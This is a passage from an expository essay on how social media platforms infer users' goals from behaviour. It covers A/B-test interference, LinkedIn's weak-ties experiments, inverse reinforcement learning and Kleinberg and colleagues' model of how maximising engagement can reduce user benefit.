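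Newer models can analyse the pictures and words themselves. *OmniTrend* (2026) reports that several such models reached rank correlations below 0.65 on image posts, where 1 would mean ranking all the posts correctly, and that its own model did better. These scores aren't directly comparable with R². People also seem to find it hard to predict a post's popularity. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's predictions were barely better than guessing.

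Prediction gets easier once a post has begun to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng and colleagues (2014) could predict well whether a Facebook photo would keep being reshared, and their predictions improved as they saw more of the early reshares. The potter could use such a prediction on Tuesday to keep some bowls back for the orders about to arrive, but it would come too late to help her decide on Monday whether to post.

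### When one user's treatment affects another

A platform can run experiments on millions of users, which averages out much of the random variation. But ordinary A/B tests assume that a person's outcome depends only on the group she is assigned to. This assumption fails when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, which statisticians call interference. Interference is hard to avoid when posts compete for the same viewers.

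Suppose a platform gives half its potters a new ranking formula that favours their videos, and viewers watch 100 pottery videos in total. The favoured half gets 56 views and the other half 44, so the formula seems to raise views by 27 per cent. If the platform then gives it to every potter, each half gets 50 views, the same as without the formula.

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) observed the 56–44 split on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform, and reported it in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*. They tested a new algorithm for choosing which promoted videos to show. To find out what a full launch would do, they split viewers and creators into three groups, and viewers could see only videos from their own group. In the first group, half the creators got the new algorithm, as in an ordinary test. In the second, every creator got it, and in the third,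 none did. The experiment ran for eight days in 2024 and covered about a million videos.

On one measure of engagement, the ordinary test showed a significant improvement, but the sealed-off parts showed a significant decline. On another, the ordinary test showed an improvement where there was no detectable effect. Zhan and colleagues could correct these errors by modelling which video the system would pick from each set of candidates, then simulating a full launch. The corrected results still describe only engagement, and the precise measures are confidential, so the results don't show whether creators were better off.

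Splitting a platform into isolated groups also distorts the results, because each viewer has fewer videos to choose from. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by creating isolated groups that all used the same algorithm. When they cut the share of creators in a group with 10 per cent of viewers from 70 to 10 per cent, viewing time for new, unfamiliar content fell by 12.3 per cent. The effect on the whole feed was at most about a tenth as large.

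In their model, a viewer watches the best match among the available videos. If a few matches are much better than the rest, keeping only a fraction p of the videos lowers the value of the best match by a fraction 1 − p^(1/α), where a smaller α means that exceptional matches are more common. With α = 10, keeping a tenth of the videos lowers the value by about 21 per cent. This percentage does not depend on the size of the platform, so in this case growth would not eliminate the loss.

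The treated and untreated groups in an experiment can also affect each other through the recommender. If it learns from everyone's clicks, the treated group's behaviour changes what the untreated group sees, as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) treats its estimates as lower bounds for this reason, even though only 10 per cent of users were in its treated group.

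Interference is central when the goal is friendship. If a new feature leads the potter to write to an old friend, the friend benefits too, even if he is in the control group, so comparing the two groups understates the feature's effect. Researchers can instead randomise whole clusters of connected people. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) notes that choosing the cluster size involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Bigger clusters reduce bias because they separate fewer friends, but they increase variance because they leave fewer groups to compare.

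### LinkedIn's experiments on connections and jobs

LinkedIn, a social network for professional contacts, has measured how recommending new connections affects whether users get new jobs, which many of them want. Between 2015 and 2019, it randomly assigned over 20 million people to different versions of its "People You May Know" feature, which makes these recommendations. Some versions led users to form more weak ties (connections with people they had little to do with), and others led them to form more strong ones. During that time, the users formed about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. The experiments did not cause all of those jobs, but researchers could use the total to estimate the effects.

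The researchers counted a job move through a connection when someone joined a company where the other person had reported working at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. They measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how often the two people messaged each other. The other was the share of their contacts they had in common:

strength = M / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2),

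where M is the number of shared contacts and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the two people's total numbers of contacts.

Ambitious people may both collect contacts and change jobs, so the researchers used only the differences in ties that the random assignment caused. In the simplest case, they would divide the difference in job moves between two groups by the difference in new weak ties. This works if the recommendations affected job moves only by changing people's connections.

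The experiments reversed the plain correlations, which had suggested that stronger ties led to more job moves. A new connection became more likely to lead to a job as the number of shared contacts rose to about ten, then less likely beyond that, so moderately weak ties helped most. When tie strength was measured by messages instead, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest helped least.

These estimates for individual ties come from the 2015 experiment, which had over 4 million participants. The larger 2019 experiment was too recent to show long-term job moves, so the researchers used it to study applications. Weak ties led to more applications in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties led to more in industries that use it less. People could ignore the recommendations, and a move to a contact's company doesn't prove that the contact helped or that the new job was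 better. Still, these large, randomized experiments are much stronger evidence than a correlation between network size and careers.

The number of accepted connections would have been a poor measure of this benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that users accept 40 per cent of suggested people with 25 shared contacts, and that 0.1 per cent of those connections lead to a job. For suggested people with ten shared contacts, the figures are 25 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Then 10,000 suggestions of the closer contacts lead to 4,000 connections and 4 jobs, while 10,000 suggestions of the more distant ones lead to 2,500 connections and 7.5 jobs. A system that maximised acceptances would recommend the closer contacts, even though they lead to fewer jobs.

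One of LinkedIn's real variants led people to form roughly the usual number of connections but fewer weak ones. A count of acceptances would not have shown this change. Counting messages between new contacts would have been even more misleading, since the ties with the most messages produced the fewest job moves. An acceptance is also visible within days, while a job move, as the researchers defined it, took at least a year.

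### What posting does for friendship and income

No comparable experiment supports the recent evidence on posting and friendship. Much of that evidence concerns loneliness, which doesn't reliably show whether a person has close friends. *Exploring the relationship between social media use and loneliness* (2026) combined 67 studies, but only five of them, with 4,388 participants, measured active use separately, a category that includes posting. The correlation between active use and loneliness was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.12, so any average association is likely to be small. But results varied considerably across the five studies, and an average near zero could hide benefits for some people and harm for others.

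The kind of activity may matter more than the amount. *Time Out*, a review of research on adolescents, found three studies that linked interacting with others on social media to less loneliness, and two that showed no link between posting and loneliness. *The relationship between social media usage and loneliness* describes two studies of Facebook users. In one, posting status updates was linked to less loneliness within a week, whether or not anyone replied. In the other, which followed 1,910 users for a month, longer conversations with close friends were linked to greater happiness.

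If these patterns are causal, the potter would do more for her friendships by answering a friend than by posting another video. But friendly, contented people may just talk to their friends more. *Social media use, online experiences, and loneliness among young adults* (2025) found no general link between how often people in their mid-twenties used social media and how lonely they were, and it also calls for longitudinal and experimental work to establish cause and effect.

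Records of income are better. Fans pay creators a subscription through Patreon, and most creators find those fans on other platforms. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, analysed the monthly Patreon earnings of more than 100,000 creators in 2018, 2021 and 2024. They grouped creators by the one platform each used to reach an audience, with a separate group for those who used only Patreon. Median earnings ranged from $46 to $72 a month across the groups, while means ranged from $149 to $373. The highest earner made over $200,000 in a month.

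Earnings roughly followed a power law, in which the density of creators earning x dollars falls as 1/x^α, with α close to 2. When α is 2, a tenth as many creators earn above a given amount if that amount is multiplied by ten. When α is 2 or less, a pure power law has no finite average, so the average in any real sample depends heavily on its few highest earners. The potter would learn little about her own prospects from creators' average earnings.

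Strauss and colleagues write a creator's earnings as

earnings = attention × conversion × revenue per conversion,

where conversion is the rate at which attention turns into paying customers. Extra views from people who live too far away to buy would raise attention but lower conversion, leaving earnings unchanged. The Patreon data record only the product of the three, so they can't show how much of the inequality comes from the way platforms distribute attention.

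The Patreon data also don't cover a creator's whole income. Strauss and colleagues left out anyone earning $10 a month or less and had to estimate earnings for creators who kept them private. Earnings became more concentrated among creators on YouTube, Twitch, Instagram and Facebook. This is consistent with recommendation algorithms playing a growing role, but the kinds of people who use Patreon may also have changed. The data are good evidence that creators' earnings are very unequal and that most of these creators earn little through Patreon, but they don't show how much one more video would add to anyone's income. To estimate that, a platform could randomly vary how widely it shows different groups of potters' videos, keep the groups from competing for the same buyers, and record the potters' sales for several months.

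## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a user's goals

An experiment that tracks potters' sales helps only if the platform knows that they want sales. Usually it has just a record of what each user did, and has to work backwards from that to her goals. The simplest approach is to assume that people choose what they want. Spelled out, the revealed-preference argument for showing the potter more quarrels is:

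1. The potter chose to engage with a quarrel when she could have done something else.
2. She knew what else she could have done.
3. She correctly predicted what each option would lead to.
4. She picked the option that best served a stable goal.
5. So she wants posts like this one.

The argument is fairly convincing when the potter buys a kiln. She compares models for weeks, knows the prices, and will still need a kiln next month. The argument is much weaker when she scrolls through a feed, taking in each post within seconds.

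Much of the behaviour a platform records is barely a choice. X's formula for ranking posts gives weight to every second a user is likely to spend on a post, including the seconds she needs to work out what it is about. Typing a reply or searching for a friend by name is more deliberate, so these actions are better evidence of what she wants.

She also can't see most of her options. X's system picks 35 posts from a few thousand candidates, and she sees them one after another. When she stops at the quarrel, she doesn't know that her friend's news is eight posts further down. Stopping shows at most that she preferred the quarrel to whatever she expected to find by scrolling on.

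The platform, in turn, doesn't know everything she knew. If her friend has already phoned with his news, she may scroll past his post, and the log will make it look as if she doesn't care about him. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in settings such as medicine, where a doctor's sensible treatment can look like a mistake because the records omit something the doctor saw. Their algorithm estimates how much information might be missing. They tried it on simulated navigation and cancer treatment, and on real intensive care data.

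Predicting the consequences is harder still. Even after a year of posting, the potter can't tell a 1 per cent chance of going viral from a 2 per cent chance. She would also have to foresee that replying to the quarrel may bring her more quarrels. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust (2026) describe it as a strong assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They cite a study of professional tennis that didn't need to make it. A server plainly wants to win the game, so the researchers could take that goal as given and infer what servers believed about where to aim. Nobody knows the potter's goals that well, so a choice that looks odd could come from an unusual goal or a mistaken belief.

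Her goal may not be stable either. Toh and Lee changed people's goals on Instagram within a single session, and some models of browsing assume that each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one with different preferences. Even a user whose goal stays the same can stop wanting the same kind of post. A potter with a faulty kiln might watch a repair video three times, then have no use for another once the kiln works.

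### Working backwards from actions to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of actions instead of a single choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a given reward, a number for how good each action is in each state, and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. The inverse method looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Economists had developed closely related mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain.

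A typical program guesses a reward, works out how someone with that reward would act, compares the result with the record, and adjusts its guess until the two match. Since people don't always take the best option, most versions allow for some randomness. In the maximum-entropy form, the probability of a record of behaviour, τ, rises exponentially with its total reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)).

The name comes from choosing the least predictable pattern of behaviour that still matches the averages in the record.

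Suppose the potter can spend an evening writing to a friend, for a reward of 2, or following the quarrel, for a reward of 1. She is then e, or about 2.7, times as likely to write to the friend as to follow the quarrel, so she writes on 73 per cent of evenings. The program infers her reward by running this calculation in reverse. If she wrote to her friend on 73 evenings out of 100, the gap in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. The program can recover only the gap from the log, because rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities.

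Inferring people's goals from their behaviour can work well. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But travellers usually know where they want to go and soon find out if a route was bad, whereas social media users may never learn what they lost by spending an evening quarrelling.

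Even if she never makes a mistake, many different rewards will fit her behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always treat the logarithm of how often a person takes each action as her reward. If she posts on 20 per cent of days, posting has a reward of ln 0.2 = −1.61 and not posting has a reward of ln 0.8 = −0.22. These numbers reproduce her behaviour perfectly, whether she posts to sell pots, to gain followers or for fun.

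However, they place all the value in the act of posting and none in its results. They therefore predict that a potter who posts only to sell pots would post just as often if a new algorithm cut her off from her customers, when in fact she would stop.

This is one case of a general problem. If a reward r explains someone's behaviour, so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where h assigns any number we like to each state, and E is the average over the states s′ that action a might lead to. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the rewards over time, the extra terms cancel, except for one that depends only on where she started and so can't affect her choices. But the average was calculated under the old algorithm. If a new one changes what her actions lead to, the terms no longer cancel, and the two rewards can predict different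 behaviour.

A platform therefore can't reliably predict how users would respond to a new feed by picking an arbitrary reward that fits their behaviour on the old one. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits, so a platform can sometimes forecast behaviour without knowing users' goals.

### Goals and mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the potter pursues her goal well, apart from some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without this assumption. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including her biases and lapses. If her planner is p and her reward is R, her behaviour is p(R). An observer who knows her behaviour completely still has to work out which part of it comes from p and which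 from R.

A hypothetical potter with reward R has a perfect planner, which always picks the action with the highest reward. She would act exactly like a potter with reward −R and a perfectly perverse planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward, even though whatever is good for one is bad for the other.

| | Reward for replying to the quarrel | Reward for going to bed | What she does |
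|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, reward R | 1 | 0 | Replies |
| Perverse planner, reward −R | −1 | 0 | Replies |

Suppose two potters use the same platform. The first loves quarrels and always does what she likes most, while the second hates quarrels and always does what she hates most. They behave identically in every situation, including new ones, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them. If the platform inferred that both love quarrels and filled their feeds with them, the first potter would get what she wants and the second would get the worst possible feed. A third potter could behave the same way whatever she wanted, so the behaviour is compatible with any goal.

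When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Adding just two minus signs turns a perfect planner with reward R into a perverse one with reward −R, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.

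The explanation that a user has no goal and just does what she does is simpler than most. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and this one contains little else. A more sensible explanation might be that she loves pottery and picks fights only when she is tired, but it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last point and support it with informal arguments. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short.

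Nobody believes the perfectly perverse potter exists. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we rule her out using assumptions we already hold about what people want and how rational they are, which they call normative assumptions. A mild one, such as that people mostly act in their own interests, is enough to dismiss her. But two people who share that assumption and agree about every click the real potter has made could still disagree about whether she was enjoying herself or making a mistake when she replied to a stranger at half past eleven last night.

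What a user says the next morning is useful evidence of her goals only if we assume that she is honest and judges better in the morning than at night. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### What it takes to get an answer

The most common extra assumption is that mistakes are random, as in the maximum-entropy method. If the potter picks fights whenever she is tired, her mistakes are not random, and using the method will lead to the false inference that she likes fights when tired. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong: the inferred reward is almost always wrong too, and in some settings a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the reward. But if people take the best action more often than any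 other, the method can still identify the best actions, given enough data.

Researchers can also build biases such as impatience or false beliefs into the model, but they then have to decide what counts as a bias. If they treat every choice of quick amusement as impatience, they will underrate the pleasure of a good joke.

Researchers can also fix the reward for one action in every state, such as setting the reward for closing the app to zero. If they also know the discount factor and the probabilities of what each action leads to, they can calculate all the other rewards. But closing the app is worth more to the potter when a friend is at the door than when she is lonely, so the same value can't be right in both states. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit her behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what she would do under a new feed.

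Observing the same person in two environments can reveal more about her goal if her actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this can determine her reward up to a constant. Platforms can create such environments by experiment, but the proof assumes that her goal stays the same in both and that she plans well, so the method would not expose someone who acts against her own goal.

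Schwarzer and colleagues avoid assuming any particular model of behaviour. They train a system on examples of behaviour labelled with the goals behind it. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals from even very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, someone has to supply the goals for the training data, and people must keep behaving as they did in that data. A researcher can set a robot's goal, but a platform can't tell from its sales records which potters wanted to sell pots.

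### An experiment with a hundred extra followers

In *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media*, Toubia and Stephen used an experiment to separate two reasons for posting on Twitter. Some people may enjoy broadcasting to an audience, while others may want followers and the status they bring. Both would post regularly, but they should react differently if their following suddenly grew. People who enjoy broadcasting should post more, because they get more out of each post when more people can read it. Those who want status gain less from each new follower once they have plenty, so they should put less effort into attracting more.

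Toubia and Stephen tracked 2,493 randomly chosen users who had no apparent commercial reason to post. After watching them for 52 days in May and June 2009, they classed 1,355 as active and randomly picked 100 of these to receive extra followers. They created 100 fake accounts with names, photographs and regular tweets. Over 50 days, every fake account followed each of the 100 users, starting at a rate of one new follower a day. This happened during the 160-day main observation period, from September 2009 to February 2010. By the end, the median follower count was 85 higher in the treated group than among users without the extra followers.

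The table gives the percentage of active users who posted more, or less, after the followers arrived than before.

| Followers at the start | Posted more: treated | Posted more: control | Posted less: treated | Posted less: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 28.6 | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| 13–26 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 15.8 | 37.0 |
| 27–61 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 27.8 | 42.6 |
| 62–245 | 20.0 | 45.1 | 70.0 | 47.4 |
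| 246 or more | 40.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 57.4 |

Extra followers made users with 13 to 26 followers more likely to increase their posting (p < 0.02) and users with 62 to 245 followers less likely to do so (p < 0.03). The other groups and the sample as a whole showed no significant differences. Toubia and Stephen suggest that users with very few followers may hardly have visited the site, and that those with hundreds may not have noticed the extra ones.

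They then fitted a dynamic discrete choice model, in which a user's utility on a given day is

θ₁(1 + s)^θ₂ + p × θ₃(1 + s)^θ₄ + θ₅n + θ₆p.

Here s is her number of followers, p is 1 if she posts and 0 otherwise, and n is 1 if she follows someone new and 0 otherwise. The first term is the value of status, which she enjoys whether or not she posts. The second is the pleasure of broadcasting, and the last two are the burden of following and posting. With the average estimates, going from 20 to 120 followers raises the broadcasting value of a post from 1.55 to 2.46. It also cuts the status value of one more follower by about 70 per cent. Whether she posts more or less depends on which change matters more to her.

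In Toubia and Stephen's model, about a quarter of users' utility came from broadcasting, on average, and the rest from status. Users in the model get utility from status every day but from broadcasting only on days when they post, so status didn't necessarily drive three quarters of their posting. Toubia and Stephen also simulated a network in which posting no longer brought in followers, and predicted that posting would fall by about 5 per cent on average.

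The random assignment makes this much better evidence about motives than a log of ordinary posting. But each row of the table includes only about 20 treated users, and neither of the main results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five groups, which requires p < 0.01.

The drop in posting could also have other explanations. Some people may have become shy in front of more strangers. Toubia and Stephen think this unlikely, because users in that group already had about 126 followers on average, but another hundred could still have made the audience feel different. The fake followers may also have responded less than real ones would, which could have discouraged users from posting.

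The model also assumes that users correctly judged how posting affects their follower count. It leaves out friendship and money, and Toubia and Stephen didn't have the text of the tweets. At the time, Twitter showed users tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first, so a bigger following reliably meant a bigger potential audience. On a ranked feed, the potter could gain a hundred followers who never see her videos.

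### Rewards and habits in posting logs

Most research on what drives posting has had only logs to work with. In *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, Das and Lavoie (2014) studied 174,783 contributions by 1,696 users of Reddit, a site divided into communities by topic. Like De and colleagues, they modelled how feedback affects what people do next. Their model gives each user a weight for every community that sets their chance of posting there. After each contribution, all the weights from earlier feedback shrink a little, and the weight for that community goes up by an amount that depends on the votes and replies the contribution got.

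The model predicted where users would post next better than the alternatives Das and Lavoie tried. Votes mattered more than replies, perhaps because replies can be hostile. Users also became more likely to return to a community after posting there, whatever response they got. Das and Lavoie couldn't tell whether posting had changed these users or merely revealed an interest they already had, though they lean towards the first explanation.

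In models like this, a reward is anything that makes people more likely to repeat an action. If angry replies bring the potter back to argue, they count as a reward, even if she ends each evening wishing she had stayed away.

Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the maximum-entropy method to 662 Reddit users and 5.9 million interactions. They represented the reward with a neural network, but compared users by their inferred policies, meaning how likely each user is to take each action in each situation. People who discussed football and people who discussed video games could behave very similarly. Comparing policies is safer than comparing goals, because a log is direct evidence of behaviour. Yuan and colleagues also make a claim about goals when they suggest that some users' purpose is to disagree with others.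 Someone who constantly disagrees might wish she could stop, or might want to correct errors or win people over.

Likes may act as a reward for posting. Researchers tested this idea on over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening, using a model of how laboratory animals time their lever presses. Under this model, people should post again sooner when their posts have been earning many likes, because waiting means missing out on more of them. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter when users' recent rate of likes was high rather than low. In a separate experiment with 176 people, changing the rate of likes changed how soon they posted.

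The model fitted about 70 per cent of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a constant average rate. That is a fairly weak comparison, because people's posting rates can drift for reasons unrelated to likes. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, therefore added habit, which they modelled as a tendency to keep posting at a recent pace regardless of likes. They compared seven models on 684,943 tweets by 2,696 people. They developed their analysis on 1,138 of these people, then repeated it on the other 1,558. Models that combined habit and reward fitted best and also did better than the earlier model built for Instagram.

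The best-fitting of several models can still be badly wrong, so Turner and colleagues also looked for a specific sign of learning from rewards. People tended to post again sooner after a tweet that got more likes than usual. Data simulated from models without rewards didn't show this pattern. The effect was larger in the real data than in data simulated from the best-fitting model, so that model probably understates how much likes matter.

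People who posted more often showed more signs of habit, and women and younger people were slightly more responsive to likes. Turner and colleagues found no link between any of this and well-being, but they say their study may have been too small to detect one. The participants were volunteers who had taken surveys on a website about happiness, and the model treats all tweets alike.

These results are a problem for the revealed-preference argument, since an action repeated out of habit is poor evidence of what someone wants now. But the model's measure of habit is also ambiguous. Suppose the potter fires her kiln every fortnight and always posts the results because she knows that regular posting sells pots. Her steady pace would look like habit, although she is following a plan. Turner and colleagues describe habits as persisting even when they conflict with a person's goals, but their data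 do not record those goals.

### One posting log, three goals

Suppose that each evening the potter either posts a video or doesn't, and that a video brings her on average 0.2 sales, 50 followers and one message from an old friend. Making a video costs her 2 units of effort. Now imagine three versions of her:

- The seller values a sale at 5 and nothing else.
- The performer values a follower at 0.02 and nothing else.
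- The friend values a message at 1 and nothing else.

For all three, the results of a video are worth 1, so posting has a net reward of −1, compared with 0 for not posting. By the maximum-entropy formula, each posts on 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent, of evenings. If sales, followers and messages all double during a good spell, the net reward rises to 0 and each posts on half of all evenings. In both periods, the three users' logs would differ from one another only by chance.

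Now suppose the platform can put one of three posts at the top of her feed. The middle column shows the expected results of each choice, and the other columns show the value of those results to each version of her.

| Post at the top | Expected results | Seller | Performer | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer looking for a dinner set | 0.5 sales, 5 followers | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A famous potter's challenge to other potters | 0.1 sales, 200 followers | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
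| An old friend's news | 2 messages | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each version should see a different post, but a system that learns only from these logs would give all three the same feed, which would be wrong for at least two of them.

The platform could learn more by changing one result at a time. It might show the potter's videos to people too far away to buy anything, so that each video brings 100 followers but no more sales or messages than before. Over four weeks, the performer would post about 14 videos, while the seller and the friend would each post about 7 or 8. Real users may be harder to interpret. A performer who soon has enough followers might post less, as some of Toubia and Stephen's users seem to have done. If the potter did post more, the platform still wouldn't know whether she wants a bigger audience or just finds a rising number hard to resist.

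## How maximising engagement can lower a user's benefit

A feed can serve users badly for two reasons. The company that runs it may rank posts to meet some goal other than users' good, such as advertising revenue. Or it may try to serve users well but wrongly infer what they want from their behaviour.

If advertising is to blame, a platform funded by subscriptions should do better. But it would make the same mistakes if the problem lies in inferring what users want from their clicks, as long as it learned from the same data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, point out that even a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's benefit would have to favour whatever she engages with, unless it had other information. They assume a well-intentioned platform, so any harm in their model comes from inference alone. Real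 platforms may well have both problems.

Their example is a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may be hoping someone will take the bowl away before he eats more, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without much worry.

### Two systems in one session

In the model, each user has two "systems". System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post in front of her. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what she really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

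- v is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time a post takes, known as her outside option.
- q is the probability, after each post, that system 2 still wants more. This is the content's span.
- p is the probability that a post hooks system 1, so that she moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. This is the content's moreishness.

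Suppose the potter opens the app to see what other potters are making. While she is interested, each post gives her v, and she gives up W to see it, for a net gain of v − W. System 1 makes no difference yet, because she wants to stay anyway. Let N be the average number of posts she sees while interested. She sees one post, and with probability q she is still interested and can expect N more, so N = 1 + qN, which gives N = 1/(1 − q).

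Eventually she has seen enough, but she may not leave straight away. If the last post hooked system 1, she goes on to another, which is worth nothing to system 2 and still costs her W. Let M be the average number of these extra posts. With probability p she sees one and then faces the same risk again, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives her expected session length, T, and her expected utility from the visit, S:

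T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If S would be negative, the user doesn't open it, so T and S are both zero.

### Ten posts, two very different evenings

The table sets v at 2 and W at 1.

| Span q | Moreishness p | Session length T | Utility S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
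| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first four rows, the posts become more moreish and nothing else changes. The potter's sessions double in length, and her utility falls from 5 to 0. Each extra post lowers her utility by exactly one unit, which is what she would have got from doing something else.

If p rises above 5/6, a visit leaves her worse off than staying away, so she stops opening the app and her session length drops from ten posts to none. If a platform raised p in small steps, engagement would therefore climb steadily until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the most engaging setting always gives the user exactly zero utility. They compare her sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

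In the last row, the potter also sees ten posts, but they hold her interest for longer, so her utility is 10. The platform logs the same session length as in the row above. An A/B test that measured only session length wouldn't distinguish the two changes, since both take her from five posts to ten, and a well-meaning platform would count them as equal successes.

Moreishness is not always bad for her. A funny presenter can make a glazing video both harder to turn off and more worthwhile. Suppose q stays at 0.8 but v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Her utility climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5. After that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and her sessions average 13.6 posts. Session length rises throughout, so the platform cannot tell from it when to stop increasing moreishness.

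The model doesn't determine whether a real recommender would lengthen sessions by raising p or by raising q. Lerman gives a reason to expect it to raise p. Fast, emotional reactions make up a disproportionate share of behavioural data, especially on busy platforms, so a system trained on that data learns mostly what people react to. For example, a potter might leave two hundred quick reactions in an evening and make one deliberate search.

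### When longer sessions do mean happier users

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and less value per item, or both.

The second case does not require a lapse of self-control. Suppose the potter wants to learn why her glaze keeps cracking. With v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0, a set of clear videos takes her five posts and gives her a utility of 5. A drawn-out series with v = 1.1 and q = 0.95 takes her twenty posts and gives her a utility of only 2. If the platform offered nothing better, she would willingly watch the series, and it would get four times as much engagement as the clear videos.

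Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. More exactly, suppose p is never above α and v is always within β of some typical value v₀. By choosing the most engaging content, the platform then costs the user at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the session length under the content that is best for her. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ = 2, W = 1 and T = 10, the loss is at most 1.1 out of a utility of about 10. If p can be as high as 0.8, the limit rises to 9.2, which guarantees her almost nothing.

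These are conditions on the posts, but the platform can't observe p, q or v directly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that one way to get clues is to insert a suggested break into the feed. Someone who is still interested will scroll past it, while someone who is only hooked gets a chance to leave, so many users leaving after breaks is a sign of moreish content.

Another option is to count how many people visit as well as how long they stay. For example, the potter may have a neighbour with better alternatives to the app, for whom W is 1.5. With v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, both of them open the app and see six posts each. At p = 0.75, the neighbour stays away and the potter sees eight. The average session grows from six posts to eight, but total viewing falls from twelve to eight.

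The platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Among very long sessions, the model predicts that satisfaction rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater, because the higher probability is the more likely reason a session lasted that long.

The model also covers pages that offer several videos at once. If each of d thumbnails attracts system 1 with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^d. For p = 0.1, that is 10 per cent with one thumbnail and 65 per cent with ten. With more options, system 2 has a better selection but gets to choose less often. In the numerical examples, maximising engagement tended to require more options than were best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues also constructed a case where it required fewer.

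### How far to trust the two-systems model

Users in this model don't need to know p, q or v, but they do need to judge correctly what a visit is worth on average. This assumption is generous because it means nobody keeps returning to a feed that harms them. Suppose the potter believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 as before. She expects to see six posts and gain 4, but she sees fourteen and loses 4. If she doesn't learn from the experience, she will return the next day. The model would then understate the harm, and her return visits would be a misleading sign that she benefits. Experiments on self-control are needed to measure how well people foresee their own lapses.

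The model also treats posts as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this because a session is short compared with the pool of available posts. But if replying to one quarrel brings the potter more quarrels, p rises during the session, and leaving gets harder the longer she stays. They also leave out habits, which could make her open the app without weighing up whether to.

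The exact form of randomness in the model seems to matter less. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a version in which system 2's interest fades gradually instead of ending at a random moment, and users behaved much the same. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) generalises the model by letting system 2 decide whether to engage and system 1 determine for how long. Only the average length of engagement affects the best decisions in this general version, which includes the original model as a special case.

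The assumption I would expect most people to dispute is that system 2 speaks for the real person.

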